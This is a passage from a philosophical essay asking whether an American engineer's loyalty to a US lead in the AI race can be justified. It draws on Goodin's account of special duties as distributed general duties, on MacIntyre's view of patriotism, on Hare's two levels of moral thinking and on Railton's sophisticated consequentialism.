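Even critics accept part of the companies' case. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race story "the most dangerous fiction", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* draws on his work. But he also says, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI could plausibly at some point let the leading country turn its lead into a lasting global advantage.

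Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, though he warns that the evidence is more circumstantial because Chinese officials make policy in private. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023 regulators dropped a draft rule that would have required companies to get a licence before releasing generative AI, but kept strict controls on content.

Critics have interests too. An American official would do better to examine Abiri's evidence than to dismiss his argument because he teaches at Peking University. For example, Abiri says the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which bears directly on whether a lead would last.

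### How people judge their own country

People without shares in an AI company may still judge their own country too kindly. In *Attitudes toward U.S. and Russian Actions* (1965), the psychologist Stuart Oskamp reported that American students rated the same actions more favourably when he attributed them to the United States than to the Soviet Union. One of the actions was building rocket bases near the other country's borders.

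The students' double standard might have been partly reasonable. If they had good grounds to think the Soviet government was more aggressive, they also had grounds to fear its rockets more. A later experiment is harder to explain this way. In *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Maoz, Ward and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a peace proposal written by the Israeli side. Participants rated it less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. Some may have suspected a hidden trap, but the terms were the same.

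Abiri cites Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, who argue that many common biases push people towards hawkish choices. This research suggests that the engineer can't get a disinterested opinion just by asking an American outside the industry. But none of it measures how Americans judge claims about AI, or whether experts are less biased than students.

### Four tests

The first test is to swap the countries' names and see whether the argument still seems convincing. Patriots have often failed it. In a speech reproduced on The Lonsdale Battalion, a website about a British unit in the First World War, the speaker describes the British Empire as an organisation with a "mission to mankind", then mocks German professors for their high opinion of what Germany could give the world.

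Simply swapping the countries' names is a little unfair, because real differences between countries can matter. The engineer can instead replace the names with the features she thinks justify the lead. Her claim might become "the country with free elections, independent courts and the most careful laboratories should lead". She should then ask whether she would still accept it if Canada fitted the description best, or if the United States stopped fitting it. Anthropic's argument that democracies should lead does fairly well on this test. The White House's call for global technological dominance does badly, since no American official would accept the same call from Beijing. The Chinese government has the same problem. In 2023 its ambassador told the UN Security Council that a certain developed country was seeking "technological hegemony", five years after Xi had told Chinese officials to seize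 the high ground.

She can also ask whether informed people in other countries agree with her. Engineers at American laboratories know a lot about AI, so they may agree with one another because of what they know rather than where they work. Lewis suggests ways to tell the difference, such as checking whether insiders have predicted changes in expert opinion well, and whether people formed the belief before or after they became involved. The engineer could also compare her colleagues with researchers in London and Toronto who know just as much. If those researchers are much less favourable to an American lead, nationality is probably influencing judgement on one side or both.

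Few outsiders are completely neutral. A Dutch minister may want orders for Dutch chipmaking machines, and a Kenyan official may want to keep using free Chinese models. The most useful opinions come from people whose views differ from what their position would predict, such as a Chinese researcher who prefers an American lead or an American general who prefers a shared project.

Another test is whether a speaker ever accepts a loss to the nation for the sake of the world. If the two aims differ, they should sometimes conflict, and a person who cares about the world should sometimes side with it. Covid-19 vaccines created such a conflict, because sharing them equally would probably have saved more lives worldwide but fewer in rich countries. The engineer might say she would support selling advanced chips to Brazil even if it shortened the American lead by a month. If she can't think of any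 American loss she would accept, her concern for the world isn't affecting her conclusions.

When Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, it gave up revenue for the sake of American security. This is evidence that it cares about more than profit, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would put the world ahead of the United States, because the loss fell on the company rather than the country. Amodei's plan to share chips and benefits with other members of a coalition comes closer to showing that, because American companies would gain new competitors. But the plan is also meant to win allies against China, so it would not be a clear sacrifice by the United States.

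The last test is whether the speaker said in advance what would count as failure. A person who never does this can explain away any result. They can say that their country's lead in AI was too small to bring a safety agreement, or that poorer countries without access to the best models need to wait a little longer. The philosopher Simon Keller thinks patriots are especially prone to this kind of bad faith.

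The engineer could write down her conditions now and give them to a colleague who disagrees with her. She might say she will change her mind if, by the end of 2028, American laboratories have kept a lead of at least a year but never delayed a release to make a model safer, or if no hospital in Africa can use their best tools for finding security flaws. Her colleague may think these conditions are too easy to meet, and they can argue about that before either knows the outcome.

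## Special duties to compatriots as a way of sharing out duties to everyone

Suppose the engineer is right, despite her colleague's objections, that an American lead would be best for the world. She would then have a reason to help the American effort, but so would a Canadian. To justify giving extra weight to Americans' interests, she needs an argument that equal concern for everyone is itself a reason for people to look after their compatriots. Philosophers have been working on such an argument for more than two centuries.

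### Minding one's own affairs

The English clergyman William Paley gave the classic version in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785). In a passage that McMahan quotes, Paley claimed that the world is happier when everyone sticks to "his own concerns and the care of his own family". He argued that people who neglected their own business out of mistaken generosity would manage their neighbours' business with less knowledge, convenience and success.

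Five years later, Smith made much the same argument about families in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*. A man usually has more influence over the happiness of the people he lives with than over anyone else's, and he knows better how things will affect them. Smith thought nature makes our affections strongest where our help is most needed or most useful.

Both men relied on facts about who can help whom, and these facts can change. McMahan points out that rich people today are often better placed to help the very poor than the poor people's own families, friends or compatriots are. The rich know that hungry people need food and medicine, and can send both through a charity such as Oxfam. So on an impartial version of Paley's argument, the rich should divide their money much more evenly between their own families and strangers.

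AI is like money in this respect. A nurse in Nairobi knows her patients far better than anyone in California does, but she can't supply the chips and models that might help her treat them.

### Where the law protects foreigners more

In *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, Goodin (1988) developed Paley's idea into an account of what states owe their citizens. He began by pointing out that the law sometimes requires a state to treat foreigners better than its own citizens, though most people assume that special treatment for compatriots means better treatment. He used long-established law as a rough guide to people's settled moral views.

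| What a government may do to its citizens | What it may not do to foreigners |
|---|---|
| Requisition a citizen's ship, with compensation, even in a foreign port | Requisition a foreign ship, even in its own waters, except in an extreme emergency |
| Conscript citizens who live abroad | Conscript foreigners, even those who live in the country |
| Tax what citizens abroad earn there | Tax what foreigners abroad earn there |
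| Dam a river and leave citizens downstream worse off | Do the same to people downstream in another country |
| Let factories emit fumes that harm citizens | Let the fumes do the same harm across the border |
| Limit what companies must pay citizens they injure | Apply that limit to people injured in another country |

For example, American law at the time limited the liability of nuclear power companies to $560 million. If a reactor in Detroit had melted down and contaminated Canada, that limit would not have applied to Canadians' claims under international law.

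There are exceptions; the United States, for instance, has conscripted foreigners who live there permanently. In many other matters states rightly favour their own citizens, for example by protecting them abroad, providing them with basic necessities and letting them vote. Goodin did not try to judge which pattern is more common. It may also be that governments respect one another's citizens mainly because they fear retaliation, in which case the law is a weaker guide to morality than he supposed.

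Still, the pattern is awkward for anyone who wants to race ahead in AI for the sake of their own country. Americans might decide, through their government, to let laboratories risk American lives and to limit the laboratories' liability. By the same reasoning, they could not decide this for Canadians, and an AI system that escaped human control in Detroit would also endanger people in Ontario.

### Two explanations that Goodin rejects

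Duties to help fit quite well with the idea that sharing a country simply strengthens people's ordinary duties to each other, or adds new ones, as a lease gives a tenant a right to a room that nobody owed him before. But sharing a country doesn't strengthen every duty, since the law requires a government to be more careful about polluting foreigners' air than about polluting its own citizens' air.

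A country might instead work like a club whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Citizens pay taxes, serve in the army and put up with some pollution because they gain more than they lose. Foreigners don't share in the benefits, so they shouldn't bear the burdens.

Goodin thinks this explains most of the legal pattern but gives the wrong answer about who belongs. Guest workers who have contributed for many years ought to be full members of such a club, yet many countries deny them the rights of citizens. People born with severe disabilities may never contribute as much as they receive, so the club would have a reason to exclude them, and hardly anyone thinks it should. The engineer couldn't use this explanation anyway, because it gives Americans a reason to build AI for one another but no reason to care whether anyone in Malawi benefits.

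### The lifeguard and the hospital

Goodin's own explanation assumes that all duties are general at root. His argument has four steps:

1. Everyone has duties to everyone else, both to help them and not to harm them.
2. People fulfil some of these duties better if they make particular agents responsible for particular tasks.
3. National borders do this by making each state responsible for its own citizens.
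4. A state's special duties to its citizens are therefore "distributed general duties", and they get all their moral force from the duties that everyone has to everyone.

Goodin illustrates the second step with a swimmer who is drowning off a crowded beach. If hundreds of people rush in to help, they will get in each other's way and several may drown. If the beach has a lifeguard, the duty to rescue the swimmer falls on her in particular. The town no doubt chose her because she swims well, but Goodin says that her special responsibility comes entirely from her appointment, not from the reasons for it. A stronger swimmer sunbathing nearby therefore does not have that responsibility.

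Hospitals share out duties in a similar way. If a hospital has 50 patients, each will do better with one doctor who knows the case than with a fiftieth of every doctor's time. This is true of almost any doctor, even though some are better than others.

On this view, borders serve to match each person with a protector. The match usually results from historical accident and convention, though an agency such as the UN Trusteeship Council sometimes makes it. A shared language or a sense of belonging may be a good reason to draw a border in a particular place, but Goodin thinks it creates no duties by itself. McMahan objects that accounts of this kind give the wrong reasons for special duties, even when they identify the right duties.

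The account is also mainly about states and their officials. Goodin allows a state to demand sacrifices from its citizens, so the engineer owes her taxes and might have to serve in a war. But under his account, she has no duty to turn down the job in Toronto unless her government gives her some part of its work to do. Similarly, a doctor doesn't wrong her patients by moving to another hospital if she gives proper notice and a colleague takes over their care.

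### What has to be true

Goodin's account gives states a reason to favour their own citizens only under certain conditions:

- **A protector for everyone.** Each person must have a competent protector. "Then, and only then", Goodin writes, will everyone's general duties be best fulfilled by "universal special pleading", in which every state argues for its own people.
- **Shared responsibility for the rest.** Some people have no protector, and others have one that is unwilling or unable to protect them. All states together are responsible for these people. No particular state has to take in a particular refugee, but it would be wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people who have no advocate.
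- **Enough resources.** Each state needs the means to look after the people in its care. If some states have too many people and too few resources, the world should redistribute the resources or the responsibilities.
- **Replacement for incompetence.** A town may dismiss a lifeguard who can't do her job, and other countries should assist or reorganise a state that can't do its own. Goodin adds that this decision belongs in a separate forum. Unless the lifeguard is clearly and grossly incompetent, bystanders should let her get on with the rescue.

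Everyone needs an advocate when advocates argue only for their own side. Suppose ten villages need food from a relief agency after a flood. Officials from nine of them argue as hard as they can for their own villages, and the agency compares their cases and divides the food sensibly. But the tenth village's official has drowned, so nobody tells the agency that the village's well is poisoned. The nine officials would have done no harm by arguing only for their own villages if the tenth village had also had someone to argue for it.

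Goodin doubts that the world meets these conditions. He concludes that under present arrangements it is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong to give priority to compatriots. Anyone who cites him to defend putting their own country first has to address that conclusion.

Advanced AI could make the conditions harder to meet. If attackers get models as capable as Claude Mythos before Ghana's government can get one for its hospitals, the government responsible for protecting Ghanaians will lack the tools to do so.

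### Partiality for every country at once

If the conditions held, the American, Chinese, Brazilian and Kenyan governments could each put their own citizens first. As in Smith's account of patriotism, every country could be partial at once, whereas the convergence argument supports partiality by only one.

McMahan describes a similar contrast among nationalists. Those he calls universalists hold that people of every nation, with perhaps a few exceptions, may be partial to their own. Many are fiercely attached to their own nation, but they grant others the same right. Other nationalists think partiality is justified "only in our case" and that foreigners have a duty to submit, a view McMahan says is not worth discussing.

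The engineer doesn't fit neatly into either group. Her conclusion favours a single country, but she isn't claiming a privilege for Americans as such, because she would have to back Canada if a Canadian lead were better for the world. She can't defend herself as a universalist either. A universalist would say that the engineer in Shenzhen may do for China exactly what she does for the United States, but she has to say that he is making the world worse.

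She might reply that people can all be partial even when only one side can win. Opposing lawyers each argue as hard as they can in court, and Goodin himself uses lawyers as an example of shared-out responsibility. But a lawyer may be partisan without believing that her client's victory would be best for everyone, because the trial as a whole tends to produce fair verdicts. A trial also has a judge, rules of evidence and a right of appeal, and the lawyer who loses can go on to argue other cases.

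No one acts as judge between the United States and China, and their contest may make a catastrophe more likely. A winner that gained a decisive strategic advantage would be like a lawyer who could ban her opponent from every later case after winning one.

The comparison works better for ordinary commerce. If the American and Chinese governments each promote their own AI companies under trade rules that both accept, the world may well do better than if each tried to look after both countries' industries. An American official could then reasonably want American companies to succeed, but her Chinese counterpart could reasonably want the same for Chinese companies, and neither would have a reason to think the other ought to lose.

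### When one state can overrule the others

If the United States had only a modest lead in AI, the Kenyan government could still bargain with it, buy AI from another supplier or complain at the UN. Each state could still argue for its own people, as Goodin's account requires.

A decisive strategic advantage would end this division of duties. Other governments could still run schools and collect taxes, but they could no longer press their citizens' claims against the leading state. On Goodin's account, people whose governments can't protect them become the responsibility of all states together. If only the United States had the power to protect them, most of that responsibility would fall on it. It would then owe Kenyans much of what it owes Americans, so gaining the advantage would remove much of its justification for putting Americans first.

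The engineer can fairly answer that the Chinese government already fails some of its own citizens. A state that persecutes a minority is unwilling to protect it, so on Goodin's account every state is already responsible for the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and other governments can't dismiss their treatment as China's internal affair. This supports Anthropic's concern for Chinese citizens and might justify sheltering refugees or refusing to sell surveillance equipment.

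But a duty to the Uyghurs is not a reason to give extra weight to Americans, and it doesn't justify overruling governments, such as Brazil's, that can argue for their own people.

### A lifeguard for the world

The engineer can also use Goodin's example to support her view. Just as a crowd of rescuers may drown one another, several countries rushing to build superintelligence may cause a catastrophe. Perhaps the world needs a single lifeguard, and the strongest swimmer, which she thinks is the United States, is the sensible choice. Goodin even says that if only one person can save a drowning swimmer, that person has a duty to do so without being appointed.

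Belic and Miklosi (2020), in *Cosmopolitanism and Unipolarity*, make a related case for leadership by a dominant state, though not about AI. They want global institutions with shared sovereignty, common courts and large transfers of wealth, like a much-improved European Union for the whole world. Even if states all wanted this, they might fail to achieve it, because they would need to choose the same route from several equally good ones. A dominant state could solve this problem by choosing first. If it led well, other states would have a moral reason to follow, although stronger reasons could outweigh that reason.

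Belic and Miklosi rely on the theory that a dominant state helps to create international order, as the United States arguably did after 1945. They acknowledge that scholars dispute this theory. They support dominance only as a way to establish institutions that would also bind the dominant state, and they consider permanent hegemony incompatible with justice. Their proposal has something in common with Amodei's coalition, with its common standards and open membership, but not with Kratsios's total rejection of global governance of AI.

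The trouble with the engineer's reply is that nobody has appointed the United States as the rescuer. The duty of a lone rescuer applies when no one else can help, but the United States could still work with its allies or try to reach an agreement with China. A country that races to build superintelligence before anyone else is acting like the people on the beach who create the danger by all swimming out without first agreeing who should go.

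A defender of national partiality could say that the United States acquired its responsibilities through history, as most governments did. But through that history, Kenyans have gained a claim on the Kenyan government that other states recognise and that they can press in court or at an election. They don't gain such a claim on the American government just because American companies have the best AI models.

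The people under the lifeguard's protection could also make the appointment. In *American Hegemony* (1994), the legal scholar Brilmayer argues that American dominance is a form of government over other countries. Liberals should therefore judge it as they would a government at home, by whether the governed consent. The book has chapters on consent at the time, consent in advance and hypothetical consent.

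America's allies might consent in advance by signing a treaty. For most other people, the engineer would have to rely on hypothetical consent, claiming that Nigerians, for example, would accept American leadership if they understood its benefits. If she is right, the American government could ask for their actual consent instead.

Critics raised a similar objection to Goodin, that his view might require a poor country to volunteer to become a rich country's colony. He replied that this would follow only if the poor country's people had no very strong interest in governing themselves and the colonial power protected them instead of exploiting them. The engineer's proposal would have to pass the same tests, and most nations care a great deal about governing themselves.

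Other countries would also need a way to dismiss the United States as lifeguard. American voters can remove their government, but they are a small fraction of the people it would be protecting. Other governments had no vote on the American framework for licensing advanced models. While the American lead is modest, they can buy AI elsewhere, and a few can threaten to withhold essential chipmaking equipment. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, other countries would have no way to remove it from the role, however badly it performed.

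Even before then, some countries would have more influence than others. In *How Amoral Is Hegemon?*, Goodin (2003) drew on laboratory games to ask how a dominant state would treat its partners. Players who needed a few partners and could choose them from many showed less concern for the other players than those who needed nobody. The results suggested that a player with few possible partners would be the fairest. Goodin thought the United States resembled the player with many possible partners when it assembled its "floating coalition" against terrorism after 2001.

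The findings come from people in a laboratory and may not apply to governments, and Goodin included the caveat "if transferable to the real world". If the findings do transfer, the Netherlands and Taiwan can expect fairly good treatment, because the United States would struggle to replace their chip industries. A country that offers only customers or sites for data centres would be at greater risk of being treated badly.

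Even if the world did appoint the United States and kept the power to dismiss it, the engineer would not have shown that her country may favour its own people. A lifeguard has to watch all the swimmers, and the town would be right to fire her if she rescued her cousins first while people in greater danger drowned. An American government that took the job would likewise have to offer its best security tools first to the hospitals most at risk, whether in Ohio or Ghana.

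## Why a reason that everyone shares does not by itself produce loyalty

Under Goodin's account, governments have demanding duties but the engineer has very few, and she may leave for Toronto once she has handed over her work. She could defend her loyalty more directly. Suppose an American lead in AI is better for the world than every alternative, people in other countries share in the benefits, and she believes both on good evidence. She might then say that she is loyal to the United States because its lead is best for everyone.

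A reason to want a country to succeed is not by itself a reason to be loyal to it. Someone abroad can want the country to succeed for the same reason as its citizens without being loyal to it.

### The foreigner's case

If an American lead is best for everyone, then a Dutch optics specialist who helps design chipmaking machines and a researcher at an AI laboratory in Shenzhen both have as much reason to want it as the engineer has. The specialist has a reason to help American laboratories get the chips they need, and the researcher has a reason to work slowly or move to California.

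The Dutch specialist could act on this reason for his whole career without being loyal to the United States. He would be like a Kenyan donor who gives to a Swiss charity because it prevents more malaria than any other. If a Danish charity began to prevent more, she would switch to it, and the Swiss charity would have no cause to feel betrayed.

The engineer feels that the colleague who left for Toronto has let his country down. If she means that his leaving made the best outcome for the world a little less likely, she has the same complaint against every talented Brazilian who never applied to an American laboratory, and would have it against the Dutch specialist if he retired early. If she thinks her colleague's choice was worse than theirs because he is American, she is relying on a reason that doesn't apply to them.

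She would probably admire the researcher in Shenzhen if he moved to California for the good of the world, though he would be abandoning his own country's effort just as her colleague did. She can consistently praise one and blame the other if she judges both by their effect on the American lead. But anyone in any country could apply that standard, and it doesn't depend on loyalty.

People usually think loyalty depends on whose country it is, and not just on which side deserves to win. McMahan describes an Agatha Christie story in which the English catch a woman spying for the Nazis. When the heroine learns that the spy is English by birth, she says she has no pity or admiration for her, because "it wasn't her country she was working for". Apparently she could have admired a German who did the same work for the same terrible cause. McMahan thinks this view gives too much weight to birth, and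 points out that no one considers Einstein a traitor for helping the United States against Nazi Germany. Still, the heroine's remark makes sense only if loyalty depends on more than which side deserves to win.

The researcher in Shenzhen may have good reasons to stay where he is, such as parents who need him or a promise to finish a project. The benefit to the world counts as much for him as for the engineer, but these reasons could outweigh it. Some people would say it should also count that China is his country. If that shouldn't count for him, then the engineer's country can't count for her either. If it should, then belonging to a country can itself give people reasons, and she could appeal to those directly, as philosophers do when they defend loyalty on the basis of the relationship itself.

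Praising a nation's character leads to the same difficulty. Nationalists often credit their compatriots with unusual virtues, such as bravery or devotion to freedom. McMahan replies that if only people brought up in a culture recognise its virtues, we should doubt that they are virtues. If everyone can recognise them, foreigners have the same reason to favour the nation's members as the members themselves do. He concludes that such merits add nothing to the case for partiality within a nation, but he allows that a group may have to be minimally decent for its members to be justified in favouring one another.

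A benefit to the world could play a similar role. The engineer's loyalty would then be permissible only if it benefited the world, but she would still need a different reason to be loyal.

### Culture, civilisation and AI

People made arguments like the engineer's in earlier contests. MacIntyre (1984), in *Is Patriotism a Virtue?*, recalls that during the First World War the German sociologist Max Weber urged support for Germany because its cause was *Kultur*, or culture. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim insisted just as strongly that France deserved support because its cause was civilisation. In MacIntyre's own time, some American politicians said the United States deserved allegiance because it championed freedom against communism.

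MacIntyre argues that people who care first about an ideal, and about their nation only as its champion, aren't patriots. If their reasons are good, they are also good reasons for people of every other nationality. For example, a Swede could have taken up the cause of civilisation in 1914, but only the French could be patriotic about France.

If Durkheim had become convinced in 1915 that Germany was doing more for civilisation, his own argument would have required him to change sides. Simon Keller applies a similar test to patriots in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on patriotism. A patriot who was loyal to her country simply because of its virtues would transfer her loyalty to a neighbouring country that turned out to have more of them.

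MacIntyre thinks patriots value their country's achievements as the achievements of *this* country, and don't feel the same about identical achievements elsewhere. He compares patriotism to marital fidelity. A man may love his wife partly for her wit, but he doesn't owe the same devotion to every woman who is equally witty.

A patriot may act against the interests of humanity. MacIntyre's example is Adam von Trott, whom the Nazis executed after the failed attempt on Hitler's life in 1944. Trott worked inside Germany with a small conservative opposition that hoped to remove Hitler without destroying the German state founded in 1871. To do this he had to appear loyal to the regime, and his work unavoidably strengthened it. MacIntyre thinks claims about the best interests of mankind are usually disputable, but that overthrowing Nazi Germany clearly served those interests. Someone who cared only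 about mankind would have wanted whatever brought down the regime soonest, but Trott also wanted Germany to survive.

The engineer can easily overlook this difference, because she believes that her country's good and the world's good coincide. MacIntyre finds the same belief in Robespierre, who proclaimed that the Revolution had given France and the Rights of Man a single cause. He thinks the United States developed its own version in Fourth of July speeches and in what it taught immigrants. If his argument is right, many Americans have combined two incompatible moralities, one consisting of ties to particular people and the other of principles that apply to everyone.

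MacIntyre's distinction holds even when admiration for a country leads to love of it, though such cases may make the distinction seem too sharp. Someone might emigrate to the United States because she admires its constitution and, after thirty years of neighbours, elections and school concerts, find that she loves the country itself. That love would be a second attachment, based on her life there. Her admiration for the constitution explains why she came, and she could lose it without ceasing to love the country.

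The distinction matters most when people begin to doubt their country's cause. MacIntyre notes that an army needs soldiers who will risk their lives without each deciding, by a neutral standard, whether their country is in the right. A government running a secret AI project would probably want the same from its staff. The engineer can promise to help only as long as she thinks helping is best for the world. Her government might reasonably consider that too little, although people abroad might feel safer if everyone on such projects had the same reservation. MacIntyre doesn't recommend unquestioning patriotism, which he thinks is a permanent source of moral danger because it puts some of a nation's projects beyond criticism. He thinks impartial morality is dangerous too, because it allows any tie to be argued away.

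### Administrative efficiency

An impartial thinker could reply that the source of a duty doesn't matter much if people do the right things. Perhaps the world does best when parents favour their children and citizens favour their compatriots. If so, an impartial theory would imply roughly the duties that most people already believe they have.

One of McMahan's two objections is that any such match depends on facts that could be different. He already showed in his reply to Paley that the match fails for people in rich countries, who could do more good by giving more to strangers abroad.

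McMahan's other objection would apply even if the match were perfect, because the theory would still recommend "the right acts for the wrong reasons". An official might tell a mother caring for her sick son that the city assigns children to their parents because this is the most efficient way to get every child looked after, and that on Monday it will adopt a system that is better for children in general but worse for her son. If efficiency were the only source of her duties to her son, she should accept that they end on Monday. McMahan doubts that any parent could see those duties as a matter of "administrative efficiency".

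The example is less persuasive for countries. Most people wouldn't be disturbed to learn that Ohio repairs its own roads because this is more efficient than having Oregon do it. Compatriots are mostly strangers, and McMahan himself says that nations are not closely analogous to families. Efficiency might therefore be a good reason for many of the duties of citizens and their governments.

But anyone who accepts this explanation has to give up the idea that compatriots matter specially. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Goodin conceded that on his view our fellow countrymen "are not so very special after all". The engineer can't make the same concession and still claim to be loyal to Americans in particular. McMahan's objection doesn't undermine her civic duties, but it makes it hard for her to justify loyalty with the same argument.

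### Different people, different tasks

Even if everyone has the same reason to support an American lead, people are in different positions to act on it. When a fire breaks out in a block of flats, all the residents have a reason to want everyone out, but the person nearest the alarm should set it off. The engineer can vote in American elections, write to her senators and apply for a security clearance, while the Dutch specialist can't do any of these things. So the shared reason could explain why she should work on American AI at home while he does something else.

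This reply is correct, but it shows only that she has a task. She has it because of where she can be useful, and her nationality matters only when it affects that. A Canadian who works at the next desk has the same task, and an American who teaches music in Lisbon may have none. She might also be more useful abroad. Suppose 300 people could do her engineering job in California almost as well as she can, while a company in Toronto that supplies software to all the American laboratories can't find anyone to fix a serious fault. She could then do more for the American lead by moving to Canada.

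An American's influence at home also gives her a special responsibility for restraining her government. If it used its lead to bully smaller countries, she could vote against it and refuse to work on the systems involved, while most of the people it bullied could only protest. If she starts from the good of the world and asks what she is best placed to do, she might well conclude that she should be one of her government's most persistent critics. Many patriots would agree, but would say they criticise their country because it is theirs.

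Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, shows what can be missing when people explain their closest ties by how well placed they are to help. When his character John, a devoted husband, is asked why he takes such good care of his wife, Anne, he says that people should help one another when they are in a specially good position to do so. He knows her needs better than anyone else does, and his affection makes the work a pleasure. Everything he says may be true, but Railton thinks Anne could fairly be hurt by it, since she might have hoped that he looked after her at least partly because she was Anne.

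The engineer's compatriots probably don't expect her to love them as a husband loves his wife, so they have less reason to be hurt. But they would notice that her account contains nothing about them. If someone in Seoul became better placed to do her work, she would hand it over and look for another task, wherever it might be.

Being less detached than John would not by itself make the engineer partial to Americans. Utilitarians can argue, as *The Alienation Objection* describes, that caring directly about particular people can be part of caring about everyone's good. On this approach, the engineer could care about a steelworker in Ohio for his own sake, without first calculating how much his welfare adds to the world's. But she would care about a steelworker in Wuhan in the same way and to the same degree. To be partial to Americans, she would have to give extra weight to the man in Ohio.

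### Habits that work without calculation

People don't usually decide from scratch what would be best for the world, and they might do worse if they tried. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) therefore distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person considers all the relevant facts, imagines being in each affected person's position, and chooses what is best for all of them taken together. At the intuitive level, a person follows fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises, and feels bad about breaking them.

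An archangel with unlimited knowledge and no weaknesses would need only the critical level. Hare contrasts him with a "prole", a name from George Orwell's *1984*, who can't think critically at all and has to learn his principles from others. Real people are a bit of both. We need habits because we often lack the time or information to work out what is best, just as no one could drive by deciding afresh at every moment how to steer and brake. We also tend to "cook" our reasoning to suit ourselves. Someone who wants to tell a convenient lie can easily persuade himself that it will do a lot of good and hardly any harm.

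We still need critical thinking to select habits. We should try to acquire the ones that will bring our actions closest to what an archangel would choose.

Loyalty could be one of these habits. An impartial person might accept MacIntyre's point about soldiers and conclude that the world is safer if those defending a decent country don't keep reconsidering the war. The engineer could say that she no longer calculates whether to stand by her country, because people who make that calculation are too easily tempted or confused.

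Hare can also explain why she feels that leaving would be a betrayal. He imagines smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the border guards. He is certain that he ought to lie, but he would still feel guilty, and he thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. Someone brought up to stand by her country may feel the same guilt on the plane to Toronto. On Hare's view, this could be a sign of a good upbringing even if she is right to go.

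It is less clear that critical thinking would select national loyalty for a contest over advanced AI. Hare compares choosing a principle to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. Wearing one is sensible if belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, but he adds that we have to weigh the size of the effects as well as their probability. Suppose loyalty does one unit of good in 95 out of 100 situations and harm in the other five. If each harm is ten units, loyalty does 45 units of good overall. If each is 20 units, it does five units of harm. Loyalty during a race that could end in war, or in the loss of control over AI, might do far more harm than that.

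Hare warns against rejecting good principles because of bizarre cases invented by novelists and philosophers, and some predictions about AI may seem like such cases. But he also says that habits prepare us for situations that resemble past ones in important respects. When a situation is new in ways that may matter, we have to think critically about whether the old principles still apply. Nobody has lived through a contest for a decisive advantage in AI, and the engineer has weeks to consider a job offer, so she has time to think.

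Hare's principles also can't mention particular people or countries by name, so "Support the United States" is not a candidate. "Support your own country" is, but it would make the researcher in Shenzhen loyal to China, which is the wrong result if an American lead is best for everyone. "Support the country whose lead would be best" gives the right result in his case, but no one who follows it is loyal to a country because it is their own.

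The engineer could try a more specific principle, such as "support your own country if it has free elections and independent courts". This doesn't mention a particular country, and it would give Americans a habit of loyalty but not the researcher in Shenzhen. However, it would also make Canadians loyal to Canada and the Dutch loyal to the Netherlands. That might work well among allies, but it would give the Dutch specialist a reason to put Dutch interests ahead of the American lead. If the engineer adds conditions until only the United States qualifies, the principle will look designed for that purpose, and it may become too complicated to work as a habit.

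Marcia Baron, who defends moderate patriotism, accepts that this kind of loyalty must be open to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that on some matters and within limits it is good for Americans to put American interests first, and equally good for Cubans to put Cuban interests first. Her patriots care especially about their country's moral and cultural excellence, which one country can improve without making another worse. An overwhelming lead in AI is much harder to reconcile with this view, because only one country can have it.

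Habits of loyalty may also fail to keep the engineer from slanting her reasoning to suit her interests. Loyalty will help her refuse if a rival company offers her a fortune for her laboratory's secrets. But her salary, friends and reputation already encourage her to think well of the American effort, and a habit of loyalty does the same. A habit of asking how her work looks to people in Brazil would probably do more to correct that bias.

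Thomas Nagel, reviewing Hare's later book *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, doubts that the two levels explain loyalty correctly even when they support it. On Hare's view, betraying someone who trusts us is ultimately wrong because it is generally useful to be disposed not to. Nagel thinks this leaves out reasons that come directly from the relationship. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, shows that Hare gives feelings of loyalty, including loyalty to one's family, little independence. People may appeal to them in everyday thinking, but only until critical thinking has confirmed or rejected them.

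Hare could answer that Nagel trusts his feelings too much, but the engineer can't use that answer to defend her feeling that she owes her country something, because on that view her feeling is a useful product of her upbringing. Nor can she defend it by saying that people are naturally partial and morality shouldn't ask too much of them. Nagel objects that Hare, who adjusts his everyday principles in this way, gives natural partiality a veto over impartial demands. If partiality has that veto, its justification is no longer the good of the world.

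Hare would let the engineer have a habit of loyalty if critical thinking approves of it. With that habit, she could refuse the job in Toronto without calculating. But if she thought it through and found that leaving would be better for everyone, Hare would expect her to go, and to feel bad about it.

### An attachment she would be willing to give up

Railton comes closer to giving the engineer what she wants. He defends consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results, but he separates this standard from how people should make decisions. A *sophisticated* consequentialist wants to live in the way that does the most good, but doesn't assume that the best way to do this is to calculate constantly.

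For example, a competitive tennis player plays badly because he is obsessed with winning, so a coach tells him to concentrate on the game itself. He learns to love playing, and he wins more. He would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse, but his love of the game is real and he doesn't have to hide his original goal from himself.

Juan, the second husband in Railton's example, has a life with the same kind of structure. When a friend asks about his devotion to his wife, he says that he loves her and that, after all they have been through, helping her is almost part of him. He doesn't mention any wider benefit until the friend presses him about needier people, and then he says that the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. He acts from love, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

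Juan and his wife, Linda, live apart and normally see each other every other week. One week she seems depressed, so he makes an extra trip, though he knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly on this occasion. But if Juan were the sort of person who would stay at home and send the money, he would be less devoted to Linda, and might become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his lifetime. He may therefore have the best character available to him, even though it sometimes leads him to act wrongly.

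An engineer like Juan would work for her country because she loves it. She might knowingly turn down the job in Toronto even if it would do slightly more good. Her attachment is much closer to ordinary loyalty than a task or a habit is. But by Railton's standard, turning down the job would be wrong, and she could excuse it only if becoming less attached to her country would make her do less good in the long run.

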